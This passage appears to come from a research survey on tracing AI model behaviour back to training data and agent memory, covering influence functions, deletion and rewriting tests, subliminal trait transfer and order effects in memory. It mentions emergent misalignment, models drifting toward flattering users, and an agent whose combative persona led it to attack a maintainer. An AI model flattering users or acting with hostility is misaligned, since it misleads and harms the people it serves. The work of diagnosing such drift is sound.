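They also change the loss used to calculate the gradients. Under the usual loss, a token's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Their loss removes this factor. When a model has learned a phrase so well that $p$ is 0.99, the usual loss gives a gradient only 1% as large as theirs does. Without the change, the phrases a model has learned best could appear to have had no effect on it.

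### What developers have to log

Every method here depends on records that a developer has to make during training. For a model that learns from its users, the most important are:

- **Checkpoints.** The developer should save the weights before and after each update, and at several points during long ones. The internal state of the training algorithm belongs with them, because repeating a run from the middle requires it.
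- **The exact training text.** Developers filter, shorten and reformat conversations before training on them, so the original chat log is not enough. Each example needs identifiers for its conversation and user, and for the model version that wrote the response.
- **Rewards.** The record should contain each user's original rating, the value of every reward signal and the weight given to each one. Without these, nobody could test OpenAI's suggestion that the new ratings weakened its main signal.
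- **Discarded examples.** These should come with the rule that excluded them, as Composer's broken tool calls show.
- **Order and settings.** Repeating a run requires the sequence of examples, the learning rates, the random seeds and the version of the training code. The sequence also matters because an early update can change the conversations that later updates learn from.
- **Origin of model-written text.** OpenAI's creature words passed from one model's outputs into another's training data. Following such a chain requires a record of which model wrote each example and under what prompt.

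These records would contain many private conversations, and some users will ask a company to delete theirs. A developer can still keep an example's identifier and its scores on a few chosen traits. But scores calculated in advance cover only the traits someone thought to measure, and before April 2025, OpenAI's launch tests did not include one for flattery.

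## Do these estimates predict what happens when the inputs are removed?

Attribution methods save compute by avoiding retraining, but the only way to check them is to retrain some models. Researchers have run many such tests in 2026, and they find that the scores help identify which training examples matter. But when they delete the highest-scoring examples from an ordinary training set, the model's behaviour often hardly changes.

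### Two checks that can disagree

One check tests prediction. Researchers draw many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, train models on each and measure the behaviour $\phi$. For each subset they also add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation over } m \text{ between } \sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(\theta_{S_m})].$$

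A score of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they don't help to rank them. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over several training runs on the same subset.

This test requires training many models. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 500 small GPT-2 models, five on each of 100 subsets that contained half the data. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, includes a comparison of four methods that required retraining GPT-2 400 times. The test takes too much compute to run on frontier models. *LoRIF* suggests an alternative that needs less compute, called tail-patch, which trains the finished model slightly further on the top-ranked examples and measures how much more likely the output becomes. Its results tracked the LDS closely for all but one of the methods tested.

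Noise between runs can lower the LDS of even a perfect method. If the behaviour varies as much between runs on one subset as it does between subsets, a perfect method would reach a Pearson correlation of only $\sqrt{1/2} = 0.71$ with one run per subset, and $\sqrt{5/6} = 0.91$ with five. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise.

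An estimate can have a good LDS even if every predicted effect is ten times too large, because LDS uses ranks, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. LDS also relies on adding up individual scores, which can fail when conversations have an effect only in combination. Suppose a model starts to flatter only after learning two lessons, each taught by two different conversations. Of the six possible pairs of conversations, the four that cover both lessons produce flattery. The four conversations are equally important, so a fair method gives them equal scores. Every pair then has the same total, so the totals can't predict which pairs produce flattery.

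The other check tests retrieval. Researchers identify or plant the examples that taught the model something, then see whether the method ranks them near the top. The two checks can give different results. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that correctly estimates the effect of each removal would score all 50 near zero and could fail the retrieval check. A keyword search can pass the retrieval check without using any information about the training.

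Both things happened in a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from made-up facts, which a model could learn only from the planted documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the documents and measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method ranked at the top. In one task, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout because each fact had distinctive words.

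The recommended changes are to use a loss that doesn't give less weight to well-learned phrases and to average over only the highest-scoring tokens. These changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

Yu and colleagues then tested the changes on a different set of facts. They deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight random seeds and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger drop means the method had found documents that the model's accuracy depended on.

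| Method | Drop with the usual scores | Drop with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK (new loss only) | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Plain gradient similarity | 7% | 23% |

Here the two checks agreed on what counted as an improvement. Most of the gain came from the loss, and restricting the average to the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. However, these facts have one-word answers, and no particular word reveals a value such as flattery.

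Evidence on models trained from rewards is scarcer. *RL-IF* (2026) applied the LDS to two simulated walking robots, using 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each. Its method predicted the retraining results much better than TracIn did. This result may not carry over to a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings.

### Training with and without a known input

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a parser to find the training sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself". They trained one GPT-2 model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. For most patterns, the second model did no better than guessing at choosing between correct and incorrect sentences. The removed sentences as a group had therefore taught those patterns, so the researchers could test whether influence functions pointed to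 them.

They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Warsaw and Poland. They scored each training sentence by its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one, to cancel out the effect of subject matter. The largest models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the best result of three methods, measured as the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the target.

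| Target | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | up to 86% |
| Words like "anymore" after a negative, and word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 got all ten right for "himself" and "herself".

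The low figures partly reflect a strict definition of a hit. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were somewhat related to the pattern and may have influenced the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links a boy to a masculine word. Sindlinger and colleagues mention concurrent work by William Dai and others, who removed the most influential sentences that a pattern's filter had missed. They found that accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of sentences at random.

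Facts were harder to isolate. By the study's figures, the Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts it had a fair chance to learn, and it lost only 261 of them after the researchers removed the supporting sentences. It also got some facts right that it had previously got wrong. For instance, with Warsaw mostly gone from the data, the model no longer tended to give it as the answer to questions about other capitals. If a model often still knows a fact after all the obvious evidence for it is removed, a ranking of individual sentences can't be expected to explain how it knows that fact.

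Sindlinger and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, with one random seed for each size. They tested removal only for whole groups chosen by a filter. They did not delete the sentences that the influence functions ranked highest, so the results don't show how much those sentences mattered.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Several groups have run that test on behaviour rather than grammar. Kowal and colleagues ran it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their four datasets covered malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" trait, removed the top or the bottom of the ranking, retrained, and had a language model score the retrained model from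 0 to 100.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait in every case. Concept Influence, which measures influence on an internal direction for the trait, did this better than an ordinary influence function on all four datasets. The approximations that take less compute were competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions. On the maths mistakes, vector filter, the simplest approximation, sometimes failed completely, presumably because incorrect maths doesn't resemble evil text.

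Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. With insecure code, the model scored about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Some of this increase may come simply from a higher share of harmful examples, because half the full dataset was harmless and the selected part was probably mostly harmful. Training on all the harmful examples alone would show how much the ranking added.

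Kowal and colleagues also tested a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5%, as ranked by vector filter, gave a score of 0.8 with no loss in instruction-following. This result is useful for cleaning data, but even the full dataset raised the score by less than two points.

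Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with ordinary fine-tuning data in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples from most helpful to most harmful and took the 2.5% at each end. In one of the helpful examples, the assistant declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In one of the harmful ones, it confidently compares two pieces of music, even though the user had suggested it might not know them.

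They then tested three changes to these examples: deleting them, doubling their weight in training, and rewriting the responses while keeping the prompts. For each change, they retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order, and compared the result with making the same change to random examples. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, which were no better than those from random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses moved the behaviour in the intended direction, and moved it more than rewriting random examples did.

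A second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, showed the same pattern. These are OLMo2-7B's safety scores on two benchmarks, where higher is safer. "Selected" means the examples estimated to have encouraged refusal most.

| Change to the data | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Selected | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
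| Weight doubled | Selected | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Selected | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | Selected | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. Rewriting had large effects, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much harm as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting examples to refuse also lowered the model's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252.

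Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene, but that deletion fails to exploit them. That conclusion is reasonable for a developer who wants to repair a model, but it doesn't help much with finding a cause. Rewriting a response puts a new lesson into the data, so it measures what an example could teach. To find out whether certain conversations made a model flattering, an investigator has to remove them, and the scores did badly on the deletion test.

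The result probably differs from Kowal and colleagues' because the data differ. Half of the examples in their datasets contained the bad behaviour, so a method that could identify that half could remove most of the source. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, thousands of examples may each make the model slightly more cautious, and after 2.5% are removed, the remaining 97.5% can keep the model cautious. Luo and colleagues cite other recent studies in which deleting influential examples was hardly better than deleting random ones. Gradual drift from millions of user conversations seems closer to the ordinary fine-tuning case.

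### Why adding up the scores fails for groups

The simplest error appears in the one-weight model whose prediction is the mean of 100 points. If 50 points are at 10 and 50 are at −10, the mean is 0. The influence function again estimates that removing one point at 10 shifts the mean by −0.1, so the estimates for all 50 add up to −5. But removing all 50 leaves only points at −10, which shifts the mean by −10. The sum is half the actual shift because each estimate assumes that the other 99 points stay.

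In general, if the removed points are a fraction $p$ of the data and have a mean of $g$, then

$$\text{summed estimate} = -p\,g, \qquad \text{true shift} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,g.$$

Removing 1% of the data gives an error of about 1%, and removing half gives the factor of two. In this model, dividing the sum by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the fraction removed, corrects the error. A language model has no such simple correction because its examples interact.

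Two blocks of user feedback can be redundant in the same way as two memories. If either block is enough to make a model flatter users, an accurate estimate of the effect of removing each one alone is zero, and the sum of the two estimates stays zero however it is scaled. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard group estimate can't capture interactions because it is a sum of individual estimates, and develops an approximation that includes them.

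A total can also hide disagreement within a group. If half of a country's users pushed a model towards flattery and the other half pushed it equally hard away from it, the country's score would be zero. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) proposes splitting groups into clusters to reveal such disagreement.

### One dataset, many possible models

Training sets some or all of the initial weights at random and goes through the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. The scores also vary. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changed.

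Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this changes what an example's effect is. A dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and each training run draws one of them. The effect of example $z$ is then a difference between two distributions:

$$\text{effect of } z = \Delta\big(\text{distribution of } \phi \text{ with } z,\ \text{distribution of } \phi \text{ without } z\big).$$

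The usual choice for $\Delta$ is the difference between the averages, which is also what the LDS tests. Other choices can pick out different examples. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

The same could happen with a value. Suppose that with a conversation in the training data, every run produces a model that flatters users in 10% of its answers. Without it, half of the runs produce a model that does so in 0% and half in 20% (invented numbers). The average effect is zero, but removing the conversation makes the outcome unpredictable. A developer releases only one of these models, and the two distributions aren't enough to determine whether the conversation made that model flatter users, which is the same kind of question as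 whether a memory caused one particular attack.

Randomness also explains some of the poor results for influence functions. Earlier researchers had found that the estimates failed to predict what happens when one example is removed, and some concluded that the method doesn't work for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer that leave-one-out testing is "not broken, just noisy". Say the flattery rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. By the usual standard for a test, detecting a shift of $\delta$ points takes about

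$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs in each condition. A block of feedback that shifts the rate by one point needs about 16. A single conversation that shifts it by 0.01 points needs about 157,000, so a test with a handful of runs would find nothing even if the estimate were exactly right.

They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, the formula for influence functions can be derived from a long enough training run that reaches any of many local low points of the loss, not only from a single lowest point. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two kinds of estimate reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. This is a good reply to the complaint that the formula has no basis in deep learning, but a weaker one for language models, whose training usually stops too early.

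### Traits that reading the data does not reveal

A language model given the instruction "You love owls" writes long lists of numbers, and a filter discards anything that refers to owls. After a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on these lists, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and published their account in *Nature* in April 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the control, in which another copy trains in the same way on lists from a model with no special instruction.

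The effect also occurs with training data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new kinds of training task it tested. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that favoured a particular animal. The teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases increased students' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it and a human reviewer would have predicted the opposite effect.

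Related traits can transfer together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found clusters in which a teacher's preference for one colour also raised the student's preference for others. The trait an investigator notices in a model may therefore not be the one its teacher had. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits also pass through a judge's scores. If so, the text of the responses might contain no trace of them.

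This matters for an agent that a developer retrains on its own conversations. The teacher and student are then the same model, which is the standard set-up in these experiments. If a developer had trained MJ Rathbun's model on the agent's conversations about plotting code, the model might have picked up some of the combative character in SOUL.md, even if the developer had deleted the hostile conversations first. Nobody has tested that case.

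Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If so, the effect is less of a risk for a company that updates all of a model's weights. The original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

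Attribution should in principle help here, since it scores examples by their effect on the weights rather than their apparent content. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open-weight models and three target animals for each. They ranked the number lists by attribution score, divided them into tenths and trained a separate student on each tenth. If the scores are right, the preference for the target animal should be strong in students trained on the top tenth and absent in those trained on the bottom tenth. They repeated each setting with ten seeds.

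EK-FAC worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, where training on only the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on everything. For the same model and elephants, the ranking was much less clear. Across all nine combinations, the gap between the top and bottom tenths of tokens ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 times the effect of the whole dataset. When Weckbecker and colleagues ranked complete lists instead of tokens, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine. Two methods based on plain gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. The researchers found no consistent explanation for which cases worked.

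In some settings, the tokens with the most negative scores passed on the preference about as strongly as those with the most positive scores, so an investigator who used the sign to decide which data to keep would have kept tokens that pass on the preference.

A different technique mostly did better on tokens. It involves training several other teachers, each with a different favourite animal, and finding the places where they would have written a different number, which make up about 10% of the data. An investigator of unexplained drift usually can't use this technique, because it requires knowing roughly what kind of trait to look for and being able to make the alternative teachers.

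### Screening first, then retraining

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these results and still argue that an investigator seldom needs the exact size of each example's effect, only a shortlist to test by retraining. A method with a modest LDS can be good enough for that. In Sindlinger and colleagues' study, even a 30% hit rate among the top ten meant selecting from an index of about five million sentences.

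*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives some support to this view. It compares 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, outside text-similarity models or shared words. Methods from different families ranked the whole dataset very differently. But two methods with almost uncorrelated rankings could still contain much the same information about which of two examples mattered more. Low rank correlation therefore needn't rule out using one method in place of another.

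For each query, their test fits a weight that converts one method's scores into the other's choices. The weight can be negative, so a method that ranked the examples in exactly the reverse order would pass perfectly. Someone using that method to find examples that encouraged flattery would shortlist those that discouraged it, unless they knew the order was reversed. Schoenegger and Roth's practical advice is more cautious. They recommend narrowing down the data with a method from the same family that takes less compute before running one that takes more. A keyword search, for example, is a poor first stage for an influence function.

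For an update that made a model flatter users, a sensible procedure would be to score all the conversations and repeat the update without the top few per cent, using a dozen or more seeds. The results should be compared with updates that leave out the same number of random conversations, because removing any data weakens the training a little. Luo and colleagues found lower safety scores after deleting the selected examples, which would have looked like a success without that comparison.

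If removing the selected group clearly changes the result, the investigator has causal evidence about that group, regardless of how good the scores used to select it were. The evidence doesn't extend to each member. *Groups Don't Move as One* warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. A developer who banned the highest-scoring user because of a group test would make that mistake.

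A negative result is harder to interpret, since the screen may have missed the responsible conversations, or the remaining data may have been enough to produce the behaviour without them. The investigator can repeat the test with larger groups, say 10% and then 25%. If removing any of these groups has no more effect than removing a random group of the same size, the behaviour may be spread so widely that no small set of conversations is responsible. The next thing to test is then the reward or filtering rule that applied to all the conversations.

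## What if the order of inputs matters, or early inputs change later ones?

Most of the tests so far treat a history as a collection of items that an investigator can remove, but the order of those items can also affect an agent's behavior. An agent that receives a rejection and then an apology may behave differently from one that receives the same two messages in the opposite order. A Shapley value won't reveal this difference, because the orders it averages over are only steps in a calculation, and each memory normally keeps its place in the context.

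Early inputs can also change later ones. An agent that has become hostile because of an early input gets angrier replies, which it then stores or trains on. An investigator who removes that input has to decide what to do about those replies.

### Which part of a stored record does an agent use?

Xu and colleagues built REPLAYLENS, published in September 2026, to find out which feature of a stored record affects a decision. Each record pairs an action with the score it earned. Suppose an agent's history lists A with a score of 0.9 and then B with 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It may have compared the scores, but it may also favour the name "A" or whatever comes first. Four edits help to separate these explanations:

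| Edit | New history | What a changed decision would show |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the scores | A 0.1, B 0.9 | The agent uses which score belongs to which action |
| Move intact records | B 0.1, A 0.9 | The agent uses position |
| Rename the actions, in the history and in the list of options | X 0.9, Y 0.1 | The agent uses names |
| Move the names but not the scores | B 0.9, A 0.1 | The agent uses scores or position |

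Ordinary tests can completely miss that a system depends on the order of its records. Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of small memory system to choose the action with the highest total score. One kind added up each action's scores, and the other was a recurrent network, which updates its memory after each record. In each of the five pairs they trained, both systems made identical choices on the ordinary test histories and with an empty memory. When the researchers moved intact records to new positions, the adding systems never changed a decision, while the recurrent networks changed between 54% and 80% of theirs. The totals the recurrent networks had learned to compare don't depend on order, but nothing in their training had taught them to ignore order.

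A test that deletes a memory also moves every later memory up one place. If the agent is sensitive to order, that shift alone could change its decision. Replacing the deleted memory with a neutral one avoids this problem.

Language models did better on this test. GPT-6 Astra's decisions didn't depend on the order of the records, and moving intact records changed only 1–2% of decisions by three versions of GPT-5.6. It changed 15% of decisions by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, although Xu and colleagues caution against comparing models that they tested in different ways. These histories were short lists with a number beside each action. An agent's notes are usually prose, and a model may rely more on what comes last when it reads prose.

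The storage system can make order matter even if order doesn't affect the model itself. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a memory that held 16 records and dropped the earliest arrivals when full. Entering the same events in a different order changed which records survived, which changed many of the model's decisions. Average decision quality fell only from 0.673 to 0.668, so a performance test would hardly have detected the change. The order of entry had no effect when the memory sorted events by when they had happened. An investigator who rebuilds a memory store from a backup therefore has to enter the records in their original order.

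### Agents that learn as they go

Order can matter more when an agent writes a lesson after each task and uses it in the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested this with an agent built on GPT-5-mini that carried out tasks on simulated websites. Without memory, it completed 54.8% of them. A memory method called ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, but lowered it by 4.5 points when they were shuffled. The gain could easily be due to chance, but the loss is harder to explain that way. On a second set of web tasks, the same method was much less sensitive to order.

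The usual order happens to begin with easy tasks, so the agent's first lessons come mostly from successes. Ye and colleagues also suspect that unclear information about the tasks and the environment led the agent to save plausible advice that it couldn't use. For example, the agent often advised itself to use programming interfaces that its browser-only environment didn't have. Giving the agent better information when it wrote its notes removed 31% of the loss, so unclear information probably explains only part of it.

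The effect of order can also be larger than the difference between methods. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) presented the same five learning episodes in three orders, with the same settings and random seed, and a different method performed best each time. With only five episodes and one seed, some of this variation may be chance.

These results limit what a replay of one history can establish. Even if a memory raised MJ Rathbun's attack rate when it came after a rejection, the same memory might have had no effect a week earlier. To make a general claim about the memory, an investigator has to test it at several points in the history.

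### Notes made from earlier notes

An agent's summary of a conversation can become the source for a later summary, which may shape the agent's description of itself. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 notes that memory systems had written from long conversations. The passages the systems cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51% in the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of these notes, leaving 17–21% of all notes unsupported.

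Citations are an unreliable guide to where a note came from. Many notes also depended on a passage that the system hadn't cited, so removing only the cited passages would leave some of those notes' sources in place.

Many of the errors are small exaggerations. One conversation mentioned that a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, that she had supportive friends. The note recorded that she was building the academy with their support. Such changes became more common with further rewriting. Over four rounds, the share of notes that had changed the time of an event rose from 8% to 70% with Gemma and from 7% to 91% with Qwen. Liu and Zhao warn that the notes they could compare also differed between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole rise.

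After an error is deleted, it can survive in leftover summaries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less obvious route. An agent follows a faulty rule and stores a record of what it did. It can later draw a new rule with the same error from that record, even if the first rule has been deleted.

The evidence that errors pass from one rule to the next is still indirect. Agents that discarded their rules after each task succeeded more often than agents that stored them, by between 3 and 28 percentage points in four comparisons. Storing the rules therefore did harm, but not necessarily by passing errors between them. Rules with a harmful-looking ancestor were also more likely to look harmful themselves, by up to 55 points. But a rule looked harmful if the agent did worse on the tasks where it retrieved that rule, so hard tasks could make both a rule and its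 ancestor look harmful. To test for a causal link, researchers could replace the first faulty rule with a neutral one, run the agent again and count the errors in the rules it writes afterward.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, ran an experiment much closer to this. They took 15-turn conversations and replaced the assistant's third reply with either a wrong answer or a closely matched correct one. A wrong reply can affect later turns by entering the assistant's memory or by changing what the user asks next. To separate these two routes, the researchers independently chose which reply went to the memory system and which went to the user. This gave four versions of each conversation, which then continued without further interference.

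One turn later, the error raised the rate of wrong statements in ordinary replies by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. After twelve turns, the increases had fallen to 4 and 7 points. But direct questions about the fact often still produced the error after it had disappeared from ordinary conversation, so anyone monitoring only ordinary replies would have concluded too early that the problem was gone.

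The researchers also tried to repair the damage shortly after the error. The table shows how much of its effect on direct questions remained, on average, over the following turns:

| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| The conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The memory route mattered more, though the design somewhat favours it. Xiao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wrong answer had entered the memory, which excluded errors that could act only through the conversation because the memory system had failed to store them. The models are also small and old. The result for restoring both is still a useful warning, because when an owner cleans an agent's memory in the middle of a conversation, the user's next question still assumes the error.

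An error is easier to trace through a memory store if the software records which inputs produced each note. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added such records to four memory systems and asked models to find the operation that caused each of 160 failures. GPT-5.4 found the operation in 38% or 46% of cases, depending on how it searched the records, compared with 19% when it received the whole log at once.

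Such a record shows where a note came from but not how much of the original it kept. *Same Ranking, Different Winner* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) examined 1,902 cases in which a search found a note derived from the right message but missed the message itself. The note fully supported the answer in only 29.2% of these cases. An investigator can use the links to list suspect notes but still has to test each one's effect.

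### Two training steps in either order

Order can matter in training even when there are no notes. Take a model with one weight, $\theta$, that starts at 0. Example A pulls the weight towards 1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and example B pulls it towards −1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. With a learning rate of one half, each step moves the weight halfway to its target:

$$\text{A then B:}\quad 0 \rightarrow 0.5 \rightarrow -0.25$$

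$$\text{B then A:}\quad 0 \rightarrow -0.5 \rightarrow 0.25$$

The model sees the same two examples in both cases, but the later one wins. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) gives the general rule. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients at the starting point, $H_A$ and $H_B$ for the Hessians, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. For small steps,

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B).$$

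In the example, the formula gives 0.25 × (−1 − 1) = −0.5, which is exactly the difference between −0.25 and 0.25. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tested the formula on real pairs of steps in several models, and the measured gap was 99–100% of the predicted gap at learning rates up to 0.01.

The order of two ordinary steps hardly matters, because the learning rate is squared. With a rate of 0.01, the gap would be only 0.0002. The gap becomes large when a developer trains on one block of data and then another. At the same rate, a hundred steps towards 1 followed by a hundred towards −1 end at −0.40. The reverse order ends at +0.40, and alternating the two kinds of step ends very close to 0. Shuffling a dataset therefore removes most of this effect, but a developer who updates a model every few hours can't shuffle next week's conversations in with today's.

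Order also changes how much credit each example should get. Without A, the weight ends at −0.5 in either case. Removing A therefore has the following effects, shown beside the influence function's estimates at the final weights:

| Order | Final weight | True effect of removing A | Influence function's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| B then A | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.375 |

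A matters three times as much when it comes last, but the influence function gives it the lower score there. The weight has just moved towards A, so A's gradient is small at the end of training, and a small gradient produces a low score. This is an extreme case with only two large steps, but the formula never uses an example's position in the run, so it can't account for order.

### Does data order matter in real language models?

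In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how the influence of a batch of data on a 410-million-parameter model depended on when the model saw it. Influence was high for a short time at the start, low for most of the run, and higher again towards the end. They checked this by choosing better data in only some periods, and found that doing so in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. This is stronger evidence than the estimates because it comes from actual training runs.

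An early example also matters less if similar ones follow it. Wang and colleagues describe an early text about quantum computing that loses influence if many later texts cover the same material but otherwise keeps it.

Other evidence suggests that order matters less in large models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes on data in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same phases of learning, and the differences in training stability between orders were smaller in larger models. But the study covers general pretraining, so it is weak evidence about a late update on a narrow set of conversations.

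Early training can leave traces that ordinary tests of behaviour miss. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn, then on all of them mixed together for 30 more passes. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could still tell examples in the first dataset from those in the last with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The traces can also affect later learning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model whose safety training had apparently worn off regained its safe behaviour much faster than it had first learned it. A hostile habit might similarly return after a developer trained it out, though nobody appears to have tested this on a deployed agent.

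Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that one example's influence on another can reverse sign during training, and can peak when the model is learning a new kind of distinction. A developer who has kept checkpoints can recalculate influence scores at several of them.

### Giving credit to an example at its place in the run

Wang and colleagues avoid the influence function's mistake by asking what would happen if an example were missing from the step at which the model saw it, with every other step left in place. If the model saw $z$ at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the change in the final weights is about

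$$\eta_s \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

The gradient is taken at the step where the model trained on the example, and the product measures how much of the resulting change survived later training. In the one-weight model, this method gives the exact effect of removing A in either position. When A comes first, the effect is ½ × ½ × (−1) = −0.25. When A comes last, no later step can weaken it, and the effect is ½ × (−1.5) = −0.75.

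MAGIC follows the same principle at larger scale, with the initial weights and data order fixed. According to *MAGIC* (2025), the calculation takes $T + T\log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing examples as nearly perfect. Researchers also have to keep the order fixed when they check such predictions, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does by resuming training from a saved state with the data in the same sequence.

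For an investigator, this is an advantage over methods that average across many possible runs, because users interacted with the model that one particular run produced. However, the answer applies only to that run, and it assumes that the later data would have been the same without the example.

### When the agent's behaviour changes what comes next

A deployed agent's early inputs can change its later ones. Suppose an early exchange adds 1 to an agent's hostility score. The agent then writes a sharp message to another maintainer, who answers angrily, and this later exchange adds 2 to the score.

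| History | Hostility score | Fall from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both exchanges | 3 | – |
| Early exchange deleted, later one kept | 2 | 1 |
| Early exchange removed and everything after it replayed | 0 | 3 |

Deletion measures the direct effect, which is 1, and full replay measures the total effect, which is 3. Deletion also leaves a history that might never have occurred, in which the maintainer is angry about a message the agent had no reason to write.

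Total effects can't be used as shares of the blame. Removing the later exchange and replaying from there lowers the score by 2, so the two total effects add up to 5, but the score rose by only 3. They overlap because the early exchange's total effect includes the effects of everything it led to.

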